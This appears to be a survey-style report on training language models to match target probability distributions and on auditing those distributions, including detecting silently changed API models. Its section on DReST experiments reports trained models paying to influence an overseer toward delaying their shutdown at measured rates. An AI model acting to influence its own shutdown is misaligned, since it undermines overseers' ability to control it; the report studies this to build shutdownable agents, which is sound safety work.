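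Soft targets raised GPT-OSS-20B's total variation distance to an even split from 0.17 to 0.79 if unreadable questions count as a fifth outcome with target probability zero. Discarding those questions would make the result look like a success, because the distance among the readable ones fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

A designer can limit these losses by using the added parameters only for requests that need random choices, since the original model is unchanged without them. This doesn't help when a single request needs both random choice and other skills, as the multiple-choice questions do.

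### Training on survey answers

Surveys provide known targets because they report the share of people who gave each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, 2025) trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's US polls, with separate results for groups such as people living in the South. The prompt describes a group and asks a question with lettered options. The loss is the KL divergence from the group's answer shares to the model's probabilities for the letters, so the targets are soft and each answer is one token.

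The evaluation used polls that were not in the training data, and again measured error with the Wasserstein distance. This measure suits ordered answers because it counts "somewhat likely" as a smaller error than "very unlikely" when most people said "very likely". Llama-3-70B had an average error of 0.138 with the best of several prompts and 0.094 after training. Guessing that every option is equally common gives an error of 0.178, while resampling the real respondents gives 0.031, which is roughly the lowest error one could expect. Training therefore removed about 40% of the error above that minimum. It also mattered more than model size, since Llama-2-7B reached 0.106 after training and beat the untrained Llama-3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters.

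Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, ran a smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-1B on 1,506 poll questions, using 70% for training and the rest for choosing settings and testing. Cross-entropy training lowered the average error on the test questions from 0.22 to 0.13, while choosing one temperature for all questions lowered it only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question separately gave 0.11, but this requires the real answers to the test questions, which the trained model did not see.

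Free-text answers were much harder. Jo also used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read", along with the answers of 100 respondents. The method breaks answers into next-token targets much as Baldelli and colleagues do. Training on 10% of the 8,714 questions only reduced the mean TV on test questions from 0.74 to 0.67. On about a fifth of the test questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any respondent's answer. The training also damaged the model's creative abilities.

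The direction of the KL divergence matters for survey data. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) puts the human distribution first, which gives a loss minimized by the same predictions as log loss. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives a formula with the model's distribution first. That loss is infinite whenever nobody in a group chose one of the options, which can easily happen in small groups, so anyone who trains with it has to replace the zeros with small positive numbers.

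### Requirements

All these methods need a known target distribution, so if a request only implies one, someone has to choose it first. Soft targets also require a list of the possible outcomes with their probabilities, while hard targets require only examples in the right proportions, such as individual survey responses. With hard targets, rare outcomes need many examples, because a small sample can easily contain too many or too few of them.

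The loss controls the frequencies of exact texts, so the designer has to choose a wording for each outcome. If the training data always use "umbrella" for an outcome, the model learns to avoid "parasol" as well as wrong answers. This is harmless for numbers and lettered options, but it can make longer answers uniform unless the examples include several wordings.

Calibration is also harder when a model reasons before answering. Damani and colleagues found that their models' reasoning usually determined the answer, so the final answer's tokens had high probability even when the answer was wrong. In such a model, the random choice happens during the reasoning, and correcting the final token's probabilities comes too late to change it. The designer would need example reasoning that leads to each answer in the right proportion. The witness advantage avoids this requirement because it counts only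 the final answers.

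## Whether trained distributions hold in new situations

Training covers only some of the situations a policy will meet, so a designer needs to know whether the target frequencies hold in the others. How much a test shows depends on how far its situations are from training. A new wording of the same request is the smallest change. New parameters, such as a different coin bias, are a larger change, and families of distributions that training never included are larger still. Prompts that imply a target without stating it are further from training, and decisions of a different kind are the furthest.

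A policy can do well on a test for several reasons. It may have learned to work out the target from the prompt and match it, to spread its probability over more answers whatever the prompt asks, or to follow a rule about the decision, such as ignoring how long a run lasts. These explanations often predict the same behavior, so a test is most informative when it includes cases where their predictions differ.

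Experiments suggest that trained frequencies hold when the situation changes slightly, but the results are weaker for larger changes. Some theorists assume that behavior in training is no guide to behavior in new situations. In a formal model by Krakovna and Kramar, an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, however that goal would make it act elsewhere. Thorstad finds this implausible, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either, because it has learned what theft is.

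### New wording and new parameters

Baldelli and colleagues reworded their training request in four ways, keeping the distribution and its parameters the same. With both soft and hard targets, the trained model's error on its worst rewording was lower than the untrained model's error on its best. The improvement therefore didn't depend on one exact wording. But a model could pass this test by recalling the distribution it had learned for those parameters.

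Testing a model on new parameters rules out simple recall, but the model may still succeed by interpolating. For example, a model trained on coins that land heads 20% and 40% of the time can handle a 30% coin by choosing heads at a rate between the two it learned.

Arabi and colleagues held out four targets from each training family. Training with the witness advantage removed 67% of the median excess TV on the 16 held-out targets outside the Zipf family, compared with 79% on the training targets. The table compares this method with supervised cross-entropy at three distances from training. Its first two rows exclude the Zipf family.

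| Targets | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| New parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| New families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |

A new maze similarly puts a gridworld agent in a situation it wasn't trained on. An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tested how the number of training mazes affects DReST agents. The experimenters started with 34 layouts, rotated and reflected them to make 272, and shifted the smaller ones to make 976. The test mazes were always new layouts.

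After 20 million steps, PPO agents trained on the 34 layouts had a length entropy of 0.85 bits on the training mazes and 0.52 on the test mazes. When agents trained on all 976 mazes, both figures were about 0.80. For A2C, training on the larger set raised test entropy from 0.44 to 0.75 bits. Variety as superficial as rotation was therefore enough to make random choice carry over much better to the test mazes.

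Longer training seems to have undone part of this for PPO. After 100 million steps in the main experiment, which also used the 976 mazes, entropy had risen to 0.845 bits on the training mazes but had fallen to 0.747 on the test mazes. Measurements on the training mazes alone would not have revealed this drop, so it is safer to measure frequencies on held-out situations throughout training and stop when they start to drift.

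### New families of distribution

In a new family, the model has to follow a description of a kind of distribution it never practiced. Arabi and colleagues tested 100 targets from five such families, including the highest roll among several dice. The witness advantage removed 36% of the excess TV, compared with 19% for the best temperature on each target. Cross-entropy, which had led on familiar families, removed 31%. The witness advantage still left an error of 0.376, large enough that the model would be a poor sampler for most of these targets.

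The prompts for new families listed the valid outcomes, while the training prompts did not, so the model may simply have spread its answers over the list. Deleting the lists from the test prompts preserved three-quarters of the improvement, so copying from the list explains at most a small part of it. Another model, trained on prompts with lists, improved on every new family but removed only 24% of the excess TV overall, although its training prompts looked more like the test prompts.

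On new families, the repaired group score came close to the witness advantage, and their confidence intervals overlapped at every group size tested. Yet the repaired group score had brought no overall gain on the training targets outside the Zipf family. Part of the transfer may therefore come from learning something simpler than how to match each target, such as that very large numbers are usually rare. Learning to be more random in general is a less likely explanation, because the model trained with an entropy bonus did worse than the untrained model even on the training families.

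Baldelli and colleagues tested 12 new distribution families with three parameter settings each. Error fell by a median factor of two to four on these families and on new parameters of the training families. Some new families, such as a bell curve cut off at both ends, closely resembled the training ones. Others were quite different. One had four separate peaks at positions given in the prompt, whereas no training family had more than one peak inside its range.

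Success on the four-peaked family would be strong evidence that a model had learned to follow descriptions. But each model's score is a median over the 12 families, so the score can improve a lot while the model still does badly on the hardest ones. There was a good reason to use a median: when asked for a number from a distribution with a mean of 1, the untrained GPT-OSS-20B once answered about 10³¹, which would have dominated a mean score.

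Changing the temperature did not reproduce these gains. Even with the best temperature for each prompt, chosen after seeing the results, the untrained model beat both trained versions for only one of the 12 models, Qwen3-0.6B. The experimenters also compared their training with the method of Zhang and colleagues, using tasks from that method's own benchmark that neither had trained on. Each method did better on two of the four models. Training on numerical distributions can therefore help with a new task about as much as training on other random choices.

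### New tasks and implied targets

In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the same small model on survey questions and draws from urns, with prompts that stated the probabilities of up to six options. Across three repetitions, training removed 80% to 92% of the excess TV on new prompts for these two tasks. It removed 61% to 72% on a task the model had not been trained on, which asked for the book preferences of demographic groups.

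These figures look better than the 36% for new families, but they come from a different training run, and the tasks differ in difficulty. The book prompts cover a new topic, but they state the probability of each option, as the survey prompts in training did. In the other run, the model often had to calculate the probabilities from a formula.

The experimenters then removed the stated probabilities from the survey and urn prompts, so the model had to work them out from the respondent's country or the balls in the urn. Training still removed 56% to 69% of the excess TV, so the model had learned to do more than copy numbers from the prompt into its choices. The model can calculate an urn's probabilities from the ball counts, but it has to know or guess how people in a country answered a survey question. Training on other survey questions may have improved those guesses as well as the model's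 sampling. Separate results for urns and surveys would help to distinguish these effects.

Models can also predict the spread of people's answers in unfamiliar experiments. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained models on participants' responses and tested them on 40 other studies. The best model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, predicted distributions at a distance of 0.151 from the real ones, and the best achievable distance was about 0.125. Training did not necessarily make its predictions of individual responses more accurate. This is expected, because if answers follow a bell curve, always predicting the center gives half the average squared error of drawing at random from the correct curve. A designer who judged such a model by individual accuracy could therefore reject it even if it matched the distribution well.

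Jo trained a model on one survey topic at a time, such as religion or the environment, and tested it on seven others. In all but one of the combinations, the model's answers moved closer to the real distribution. The largest gains were from COVID-19 to trust in institutions, from politics to trust in institutions, and from technology companies to the culture around technology. Jo attributes the pattern to correlations between people's opinions on these topics.

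That may explain why some pairs did better than others, but nearly all of them may have improved because the models learned to spread their probability more evenly. Untrained models often put too much probability on one option, so this would help on almost any survey question. In Jo's main experiment, choosing one temperature for all questions produced more than half as much improvement as training did. Comparing each single-topic model with the untrained model at its best temperature would show how much of the transfer depends on the topic.

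Jo also found direct evidence of such a habit. After training on surveys, the model spread its probability more widely on MMLU, where each question has one correct answer, and its accuracy fell on almost all of the 15 subjects shown. The surveys and MMLU both use lettered options, so the model may have learned to spread its probability whenever a question has them. The model trained on short free-text answers from *Family Feud* became more confident and more accurate on MMLU.

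A simple control tests whether a model has only learned to spread its probability across outcomes. The prompt states a distribution but asks for the most likely outcome instead of a random one. A model with this habit will still vary its answers, while one that has learned to follow the request should give the same answer every time.

### Open-ended requests

Requests such as "name a random city" are even less like the training on numbers. Baldelli and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 102 such requests. All 12 models spread their probability over more first tokens after training with soft targets, often ten to a hundred times as many, and 11 did so with hard targets. The share of distinct answers rose significantly for eight models under both methods.

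They also used NoveltyBench, whose utility score gives credit for answers that are both different and good. Utility rose for eight models. The table shows two models that improved and three that got worse in some way. Each cell gives the result for the untrained model, then with soft targets, then with hard targets.

| Model | Different answers (%) | NoveltyBench utility |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10.9 / 49.1 / 35.9 | 3.39 / 4.10 / 3.85 |
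| Gemma-3-27B | 5.8 / 40.1 / 30.0 | 2.27 / 2.86 / 2.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36.2 / 73.0 / 77.1 | 3.79 / 2.18 / 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4 / 18.8 / 17.9 | 3.39 / 3.13 / 3.18 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 56.9 / 45.3 / 45.9 | 2.64 / 1.65 / 2.04 |

After training, GPT-OSS-20B's answers were more varied but less useful. Llama-3.2-3B repeated itself more, even though its number of likely first tokens had roughly tripled. More variety at the first token therefore doesn't guarantee more varied answers, and neither does higher token entropy, as discussed in the section on entropy bonuses.

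As in the similar test of GAPO, these requests have no target frequencies, so the results measure only variety. The test of answer positions in medical multiple-choice questions has a target, an even split over four positions. Among questions that a program could read, most models moved closer to this target, and four did so significantly with soft targets. For Qwen3-14B, the TV distance fell from 0.28 to 0.18 with soft targets and 0.19 with hard ones. But for Llama-3.2-3B, which started closest to an even split at 0.07, the distance rose to 0.19 with either method. The formatting failures described in the previous section also make some of the gains misleading.

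### A costly way to influence shutdown

The hardest test so far was of models trained with DReST. In training, they chose between a short run and a long run, both guaranteed. In the test, they were offered two gambles and could pay to change the chance of an early shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues give an example in the earlier version of their paper. By default, a human overseer shuts the agent down early with probability 0.9. The agent collects 21 coins if this happens and 46 if shutdown comes late. If it influences the overseer, the chance of early shutdown falls to 0.25, but the agent collects only 8 coins in a short run and 30 in a long one. The expected totals are

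0.9 × 21 + 0.1 × 46 = 23.5 without influence, and

0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 30 = 24.5 with it.

An agent that maximizes expected coins will influence the overseer. A neutral agent should compare only runs of the same length. It does worse in both short and long runs if it influences the overseer, so it should not do so.

The reason is that an agent willing to leave the length of its run to chance should not give up anything to change the odds. Suppose you can't decide between two restaurants and are about to toss a coin. A friend offers to weight the coin toward one of them, but if you accept, you will get a smaller meal at whichever restaurant you go to. If you wanted the favored restaurant enough to accept, you could have skipped the toss and eaten a full meal there.

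Cullen and colleagues call the principle behind this "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts" and consider it a plausible requirement for any competent agent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves the stronger conclusion that, given neutrality and some other conditions, the agent acts to maximize expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is.

One gap in the argument is that random choices in training don't show why the agent chooses at random. It may have learned to pick randomly between the options that look best, without learning any principle that also applies to gambles. Such an agent would influence shutdown about half the time.

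An agent can also randomize to achieve a particular split. In the restaurant example, you set the odds yourself, but in the test the overseer sets them at 90/10. An agent that had learned to aim for equal numbers of short and long runs might give something up to move those odds to 25/75, which is closer to even. The delivery robot's designer could want this behavior. If a traffic signal sent the robot over the left bridge 90% of the time, it should perhaps use some extra fuel to even out the wear. Two agents can therefore have the same 50/50 choice distribution in training and rightly make opposite decisions in this test.

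Neutrality also gives an agent no reason to refuse influence it can get without giving anything up, and a neutral agent should accept influence that improves its results at every length. This is why the proof mentioned earlier assumes that resisting shutdown always requires giving something up.

### Results of the influence tests

The earlier version of the paper tested Llama-3.2-3B on 100 prompts like the example. A model trained with an ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST model did so 47% of the time. The difference is large, but choosing between two options at random would give a rate similar to the DReST model's. The prompt also stated that influence would give a higher expected value, which may have made the ordinary model more likely to choose it.

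The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* used larger models and 500 prompts. Influencing shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The experimenters again read the models' probabilities directly. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A habit of choosing at random doesn't explain these drops, because it would have moved both models toward 0.5. Qwen fell past 0.5, and Llama started below it and fell further.

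Before training, influence was the more likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama. After training, those shares fell to 0.6% and 0%. The remaining probability of choosing influence therefore comes almost entirely from prompts where the model is more likely to decline but still sometimes chooses influence.

Setting the temperature to zero would nearly eliminate influence on these prompts, but it would also eliminate the random choice between run lengths that DReST is supposed to produce. At ordinary temperature, a 30% chance of influencing shutdown is still high for a safety measure. Given ten independent opportunities at that rate, an agent would influence shutdown at least once 97% of the time.

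### Controls for what the models learned

Three further sets of 200 prompts help show which rule the models follow. In the first, influence raises both the score at every length and the expected score. In the second, it does not lower the score at any length. In the third, it lowers both. The table compares what different rules predict with what the trained models did. The predictions assume that longer runs have higher scores, so influence raises the expected score in the second set too.

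| Rule or model | Costly but raises expected score | Better at every length | No cost | Worse on both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize expected score | Influence | Influence | Influence | Decline |
| Pick an option at random | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time | Half the time |
| Never influence shutdown | Decline | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Neutrality | Decline | Influence | Either | Decline |
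| Qwen3-8B after DReST | Leans toward declining | Favors influence | Nearly indifferent | Leans toward declining |
| Llama-3.1-8B after DReST | Leans toward declining | Reluctant | Reluctant | Leans toward declining |

Qwen's choices fit neutrality best. However, its preferences are weak even when influence is worse in every way, a case where any competent agent would refuse it. Qwen may have learned the rule only partly, so that it still sometimes chooses at random.

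Llama became less likely to influence shutdown, even when influencing it was better at every length. The argument from neutrality doesn't predict this result, though an operator who only wants agents that accept shutdown might welcome it. Llama may have learned to avoid options that mention influencing shutdown, or to choose the default. Either habit could fail when the same opportunity is worded differently, for example as a routine change to a schedule.

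The models' explanations don't reveal the rule either. In the earlier experiment, the DReST model gave its answer first and then a reason. When it pressed the button for a longer run, it said this gave access to the more valuable coin. When it didn't press, one of its explanations was that the button offered no immediate advantage. Neither explanation mentioned indifference between run lengths.

A few more controls would separate the remaining possibilities. In the main test, influence always makes long runs more likely, so a model that had come to prefer short runs would also decline to use it. An experimenter could detect this preference by offering the model a way to bring shutdown forward that requires a sacrifice, because a neutral agent should refuse that offer too. To test whether a model is aiming for an even split, the experimenter could vary the default odds while keeping the required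 sacrifice the same. A model with that aim would make the sacrifice to correct a 90/10 default but not to change a 50/50 one.

All these tests also state every probability and score of the gambles in the prompt. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents that operate computers and browse the web, which would have to notice for themselves that an action affects when they get shut down, and estimate what they would lose by taking it. They expect neutrality to carry over better than full agreement with human values, because it is a simpler condition and run length is easy to observe and reward. They plan to test this by comparing neutrality with other conditions outside the training distribution.

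## Auditing a trained distribution

An auditor has to judge a policy's probabilities from a limited number of runs. A trained policy is harder to check than a coin, because it may behave differently on each prompt or remember earlier runs. The company that serves it may also replace it without telling anyone.

### Steps of an audit

The auditor should first write down the claim. "The model chooses evenly" is too vague to test because it gives no tolerance and does not specify whether the split must hold on every prompt. A testable version is "on each of these 100 prompts, the model chooses the long run between 45% and 55% of the time". The claim also needs rules for sorting answers into outcomes and for handling invalid answers.

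The next step is to fix the prompts, the model version and the sampling settings. An audit covers only the situations it samples, so the prompts should resemble those the policy will receive in use, and the settings should match those of the deployed model. If the deployed model has a long system prompt and runs at temperature 0.7, an audit without the system prompt at temperature 1 measures a different choice distribution. If an outside random generator makes the choices, the auditor can replay the generator's log instead of using statistics.

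The auditor then draws independent runs and should decide in advance how many. Someone who tests for a deviation after every batch, and stops at the first significant one, will eventually reject even a perfect sampler. Some statistical methods allow repeated checks, and *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses one based on *e-values* to monitor a model for changes over time. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. If an auditor multiplies the scores from successive batches of a perfect sampler, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the auditor checks.

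The auditor interprets the results by comparing them with those of a perfect sampler. Arabi and colleagues draw between 500 and 5,000 answers per target and simulate a perfect sampler with the same number of draws to get the baseline for excess TV. The same simulation can also give a p-value, the share of simulated runs that miss the target by at least as much as the policy did.

The audit should report the size of the deviation, with an interval around it, next to the p-value, because the p-value depends on the number of draws as well as on the deviation. For example, a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time will typically be about three standard errors from fair after 100,000 flips, but its TV distance from a fair coin is only 0.005.

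### Draws needed for a single rate

With n independent draws, the estimate of a probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 3 percentage points therefore takes (1.96 × 0.5/0.03)², or about 1,070 draws. A margin of 5 points takes about 380 draws, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600.

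These sample sizes are too small to reliably detect a deviation as large as the margin. If the true rate is 53%, an audit with 1,070 draws has only an even chance of finding a significant difference from 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,200 draws.

A policy can be off target even when a test finds no significant difference. A 12–8 split in 20 draws, for example, is compatible with true rates of both 50% and 75%. It is safer to accept a claim only if the whole confidence interval lies within the stated tolerance. With a tolerance of 45% to 55%, a policy with a true rate of exactly 50% passes this test 81% of the time with 1,070 draws and 99% of the time with 2,000.

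A deviation from the target distribution can be statistically significant but small. In the earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a language model trained with DReST chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times. Over 1,000 trials, a fair coin has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the long-run rate of 43.6% is four standard errors below an even split. A fair coin would deviate that far in only about one in 20,000 audits. Yet the TV distance is only 0.064, and the excess TV is 0.051. The 95% interval for the long-run rate is 40.5% to 46.7%. This rules out exact balance and supports a claim that the rate is between 40% and 60%, but leaves a claim of 45% to 55% undecided.

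### Targets with many outcomes

Statisticians call the general problem *identity testing*. The tester draws from an unknown distribution over k outcomes and has to decide whether it equals the target or is at least ε away in TV distance. This takes on the order of √k/ε² draws, whereas estimating the whole distribution to within ε takes on the order of k/ε². For 10,000 outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 draws versus 1,000,000. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of draws scales rather than exactly how many are needed.

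Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, worked out how the cost depends on δ, the acceptable probability of a wrong verdict. Up to a constant factor, the number of draws is

(√(k · log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε².

When k is large, demanding a much smaller δ therefore takes fairly few extra draws. For a uniform target, a simple test provably needs no more draws than this. The tester measures the TV distance between the observed frequencies and the target, and rejects the policy if that distance exceeds a suitable threshold.

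Measured total variation (TV) distance is badly wrong when draws are scarce. Excess TV, the measured TV minus a perfect sampler's expected TV, can then reveal a fault but greatly understate its size. Suppose a policy should choose evenly among 1,000 options, and the auditor draws 200 answers. A perfect sampler would have a measured TV of about 0.819, because most options never come up. A policy that only ever uses 500 of the options would have one of about 0.835. The gap is about four times the typical random variation in either figure, so the test can usually tell the two apart. But the excess TV is only 0.016, while the 500-option policy's true distance from the target is 0.5.

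Identity testing is also stricter than most designers need. A trained policy will almost never match its target exactly, and the test guarantees nothing about policies that are close but not identical. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies *tolerant* testing, which distinguishes "close enough" from "too far". If the limit for "close enough" is half the limit for "too far", the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k/log k instead of √k, where k is the number of outcomes. For 10,000 outcomes, k/log k is about 1,100 and √k is 100. Tolerant testing therefore needs many samples when the target has many outcomes, and an auditor may do better to group the outcomes into a few categories before sampling. With two or ten outcomes, the auditor can simply estimate every frequency.

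### Pooled counts and per-prompt frequencies

The DReST model apparently answered 1,000 different prompts once each. Its randomization can't be judged from the total counts, because a model that always chose the long run on 436 prompts and the short run on the other 564 would produce the same totals. The reported average length entropy of 0.966 bits is better evidence, because a prompt with a fixed choice has an entropy of zero. If the figure is accurate, the model had a fixed choice on at most 3.4% of the prompts.

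An auditor has to repeat each prompt to measure how random the policy's answers to it are. The table compares four policies that all choose the long run half the time overall. The third column gives the standard deviation, across prompts, of how often each prompt gets the long run when the auditor draws 50 answers to it. The fourth gives the chance that two answers to the same prompt match.

| Probability of the long run | Average entropy (bits) | Standard deviation, 50 draws | Two answers match |
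|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every prompt | 1.00 | 0.07 | 50% |
| 21% on half the prompts, 79% on the rest | 0.74 | 0.30 | 67% |
| 50% on three-quarters of prompts, 0% or 100% on the rest | 0.75 | 0.26 | 63% |
| 0% on half the prompts, 100% on the rest | 0.00 | 0.50 | 100% |

The two middle policies both fit the average of about 0.75 bits that DReST agents reached in new gridworlds. Their standard deviations are also similar, so a single summary number will not separate them well, but a histogram of the per-prompt frequencies will. The 21/79 policy has clusters near 0.21 and 0.79, while the other has a large cluster near 0.5 and small ones at exactly 0 and 1.

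An auditor who can only draw a few answers per prompt can draw two for each of many prompts and count how often the two match. For two outcomes, the expected match rate is one half plus twice the average squared distance between a prompt's probability of one outcome and 50%. With 500 prompts, a fair policy's match rate has a standard error of 2.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from every other policy in the table. This method can show that some prompts are unbalanced, but not which ones. Identifying them takes more draws per prompt, although ten are enough to detect prompts that always get the same answer, since a fair coin gives ten identical results only 0.2% of the time.

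Repeating prompts can also make an estimate of the overall rate less precise than the number of answers suggests. Suppose an auditor draws 50 answers to each of 20 prompts, and the model always makes the same choice on a given prompt. The 1,000 answers then provide no more information about the overall rate than one answer per prompt would. The standard error is 11 percentage points, not the 1.6 points the auditor would calculate by treating all 1,000 answers as independent.

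Because shuffling the options can hide a preference for one position, the auditor should treat each order as a separate prompt.

Testing each prompt separately produces false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, about 10 of 200 perfectly balanced prompts will fail the test. The auditor can divide the threshold by the number of prompts, which lowers it to 0.025%. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real deviation then takes about 2.6 times as many draws per prompt.

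### Runs that affect each other

These calculations assume that one run does not influence the next. The auditor should therefore start every run in a new conversation and reset any memory or files the agent can change, as in DReST training.

Providers can also make answers depend on each other. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that one of the commercial language model services it examined disclosed *semantic caching*, in which a service can answer a request by reusing its answer to an earlier, similar one. Fifty draws from such a service might contain only one random choice.

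Dependence between draws can make a sample look more informative than it is. If a policy repeats its previous choice 75% of the time, it may still choose each of two options half the time overall, but 1,070 draws estimate that rate only as precisely as about 360 independent ones. A policy that alternates between the options causes the opposite problem, because its counts match the target more closely than independent draws usually would.

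To look for dependence, the auditor can compare the choices in consecutive runs. These match about half the time for a fair coin, 75% of the time for the policy that tends to repeat itself, and never for the alternating policy. It also helps to compare runs two or more steps apart, because a policy that repeats the pattern left, left, right, right matches half the time on consecutive runs, as a fair coin does, but never on runs two steps apart.

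If the deployed agent will keep its memory between runs, clearing that memory before each test run doesn't match how the agent will be used. The auditor can instead start many separate copies of the agent, let each work through a series of tasks, and compare their choices at the same point in the series. Each copy then supplies one independent draw for that point.

### Reading probabilities from the model

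Anyone who has a model's weights can compute its probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. Arabi and colleagues did this for 27 targets and found that training with the witness advantage lowered the median TV distance from 0.37 to 0.09.

An outsider can read a model's probabilities only if the provider returns them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, to reach 710 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. Of these, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, but only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that providers also report probabilities only along the text the model wrote, not for other texts it could have written.

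A list of only the most likely tokens can omit a possible answer. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) warns that an option missing from the list does not have a probability of zero. The auditor knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) therefore adds up the listed probabilities of all valid answers. If the total is below 0.90, the study excludes that case from any analysis that needs the full distribution.

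As with soft targets, the probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the token that ends it. But a model may begin with a comment, as *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes, so the first token may not be part of the answer.

Log-probabilities can also change between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1, the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages, so an auditor should average several readings. This happens partly because a provider processes many customers' requests together and on different machines, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

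Finally, the auditor has to apply the deployed sampling settings to these probabilities. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 95% and 5%, and the deployed system uses top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.9. The first option alone exceeds the cutoff, so the system never produces the second.

### Models that reason before answering

In the earlier DReST test, the model answered before it reasoned, so the probabilities at the answer fully described how it would choose. Many models reason first, so the probabilities at the answer describe only how they would choose after that particular reasoning.

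*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes the overall probability of an answer y as a sum over every possible reasoning text z:

P(y) = Σ P(z) · P(y | z).

Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead it to choose left with probability 0.99, and the other half lead it to choose right with probability 0.99. The model chooses each side half the time overall, but its probabilities after any one reasoning text are split 99/1. An auditor who measured these probabilities after only one reasoning text per prompt would conclude that the model hardly randomizes.

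Forcing the model to answer without reasoning measures a different distribution, so it does not solve the problem. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) treats the probabilities of the final answers as a sequence that changes during reasoning, so the result also depends on where the auditor interrupts the model.

The sum has too many terms to compute, but an auditor can sample reasoning texts and average the answer probabilities that follow them. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses such an average to approximate a model's answer distribution. In the 99/1 example, averaging is only about 4% more efficient than counting final answers, because nearly all the randomness is in the reasoning. Counting is also simpler and needs no access to probabilities. Averaging helps more when the answer is still uncertain after the reasoning is complete.

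### Detecting a changed model

An audit describes the model the provider served at the time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test for whether two sources serve the same model. The sources can be a copy of the published weights and a commercial service, or the same service at different times. The test collects answers to the same prompts from both sources and compares them character by character or token by token, to check whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, it repeats the comparison many times with the answers shuffled between the two sources.

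With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including watermarking and storing the weights at lower precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used it to audit 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 had different output distributions from the published weights.

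Some of these differences would affect a trained distribution directly. One provider, Perplexity, failed every test, and its answers appeared less varied than the original model's. In one example, its three continuations of a text about a book all gave the same publisher and year, while the original model's continuations varied. A policy trained to randomize could lose that behavior on such a service even if the published weights were perfectly calibrated.

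Frequent monitoring calls for cheaper tests. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method sends a single letter, requests one token, and compares the average log-probabilities over time. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test of Gao, Liang and Guestrin. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they could not confirm. Two providers declined to share details, although one said that it makes changes regularly.

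A second method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026), uses only the tokens that the model writes. It looks for *border inputs*, on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At a temperature near zero, a tied model still produces both tokens, but a very small change in their scores makes it produce one of them almost every time. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the split becomes 50.25 to 49.75, which would take about 300,000 draws to detect. At temperature 0.001, the odds become 22,000 to 1, and ten draws are enough.

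The method finds border inputs by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Finding them took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints tested. Monitoring then cost one-thirtieth as much as with earlier methods that use only output tokens.

A provider that wants to avoid detection could recognize unusual test inputs and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses ordinary-looking requests and sends each one only once. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that honest providers' undocumented temperatures, penalties and default system prompts also change the answers, so a simple comparison can mistake a settings difference for a substituted model. Telling the two apart matters less in an audit of frequencies, because a changed temperature can shift a 70/30 split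 as much as a different model can.

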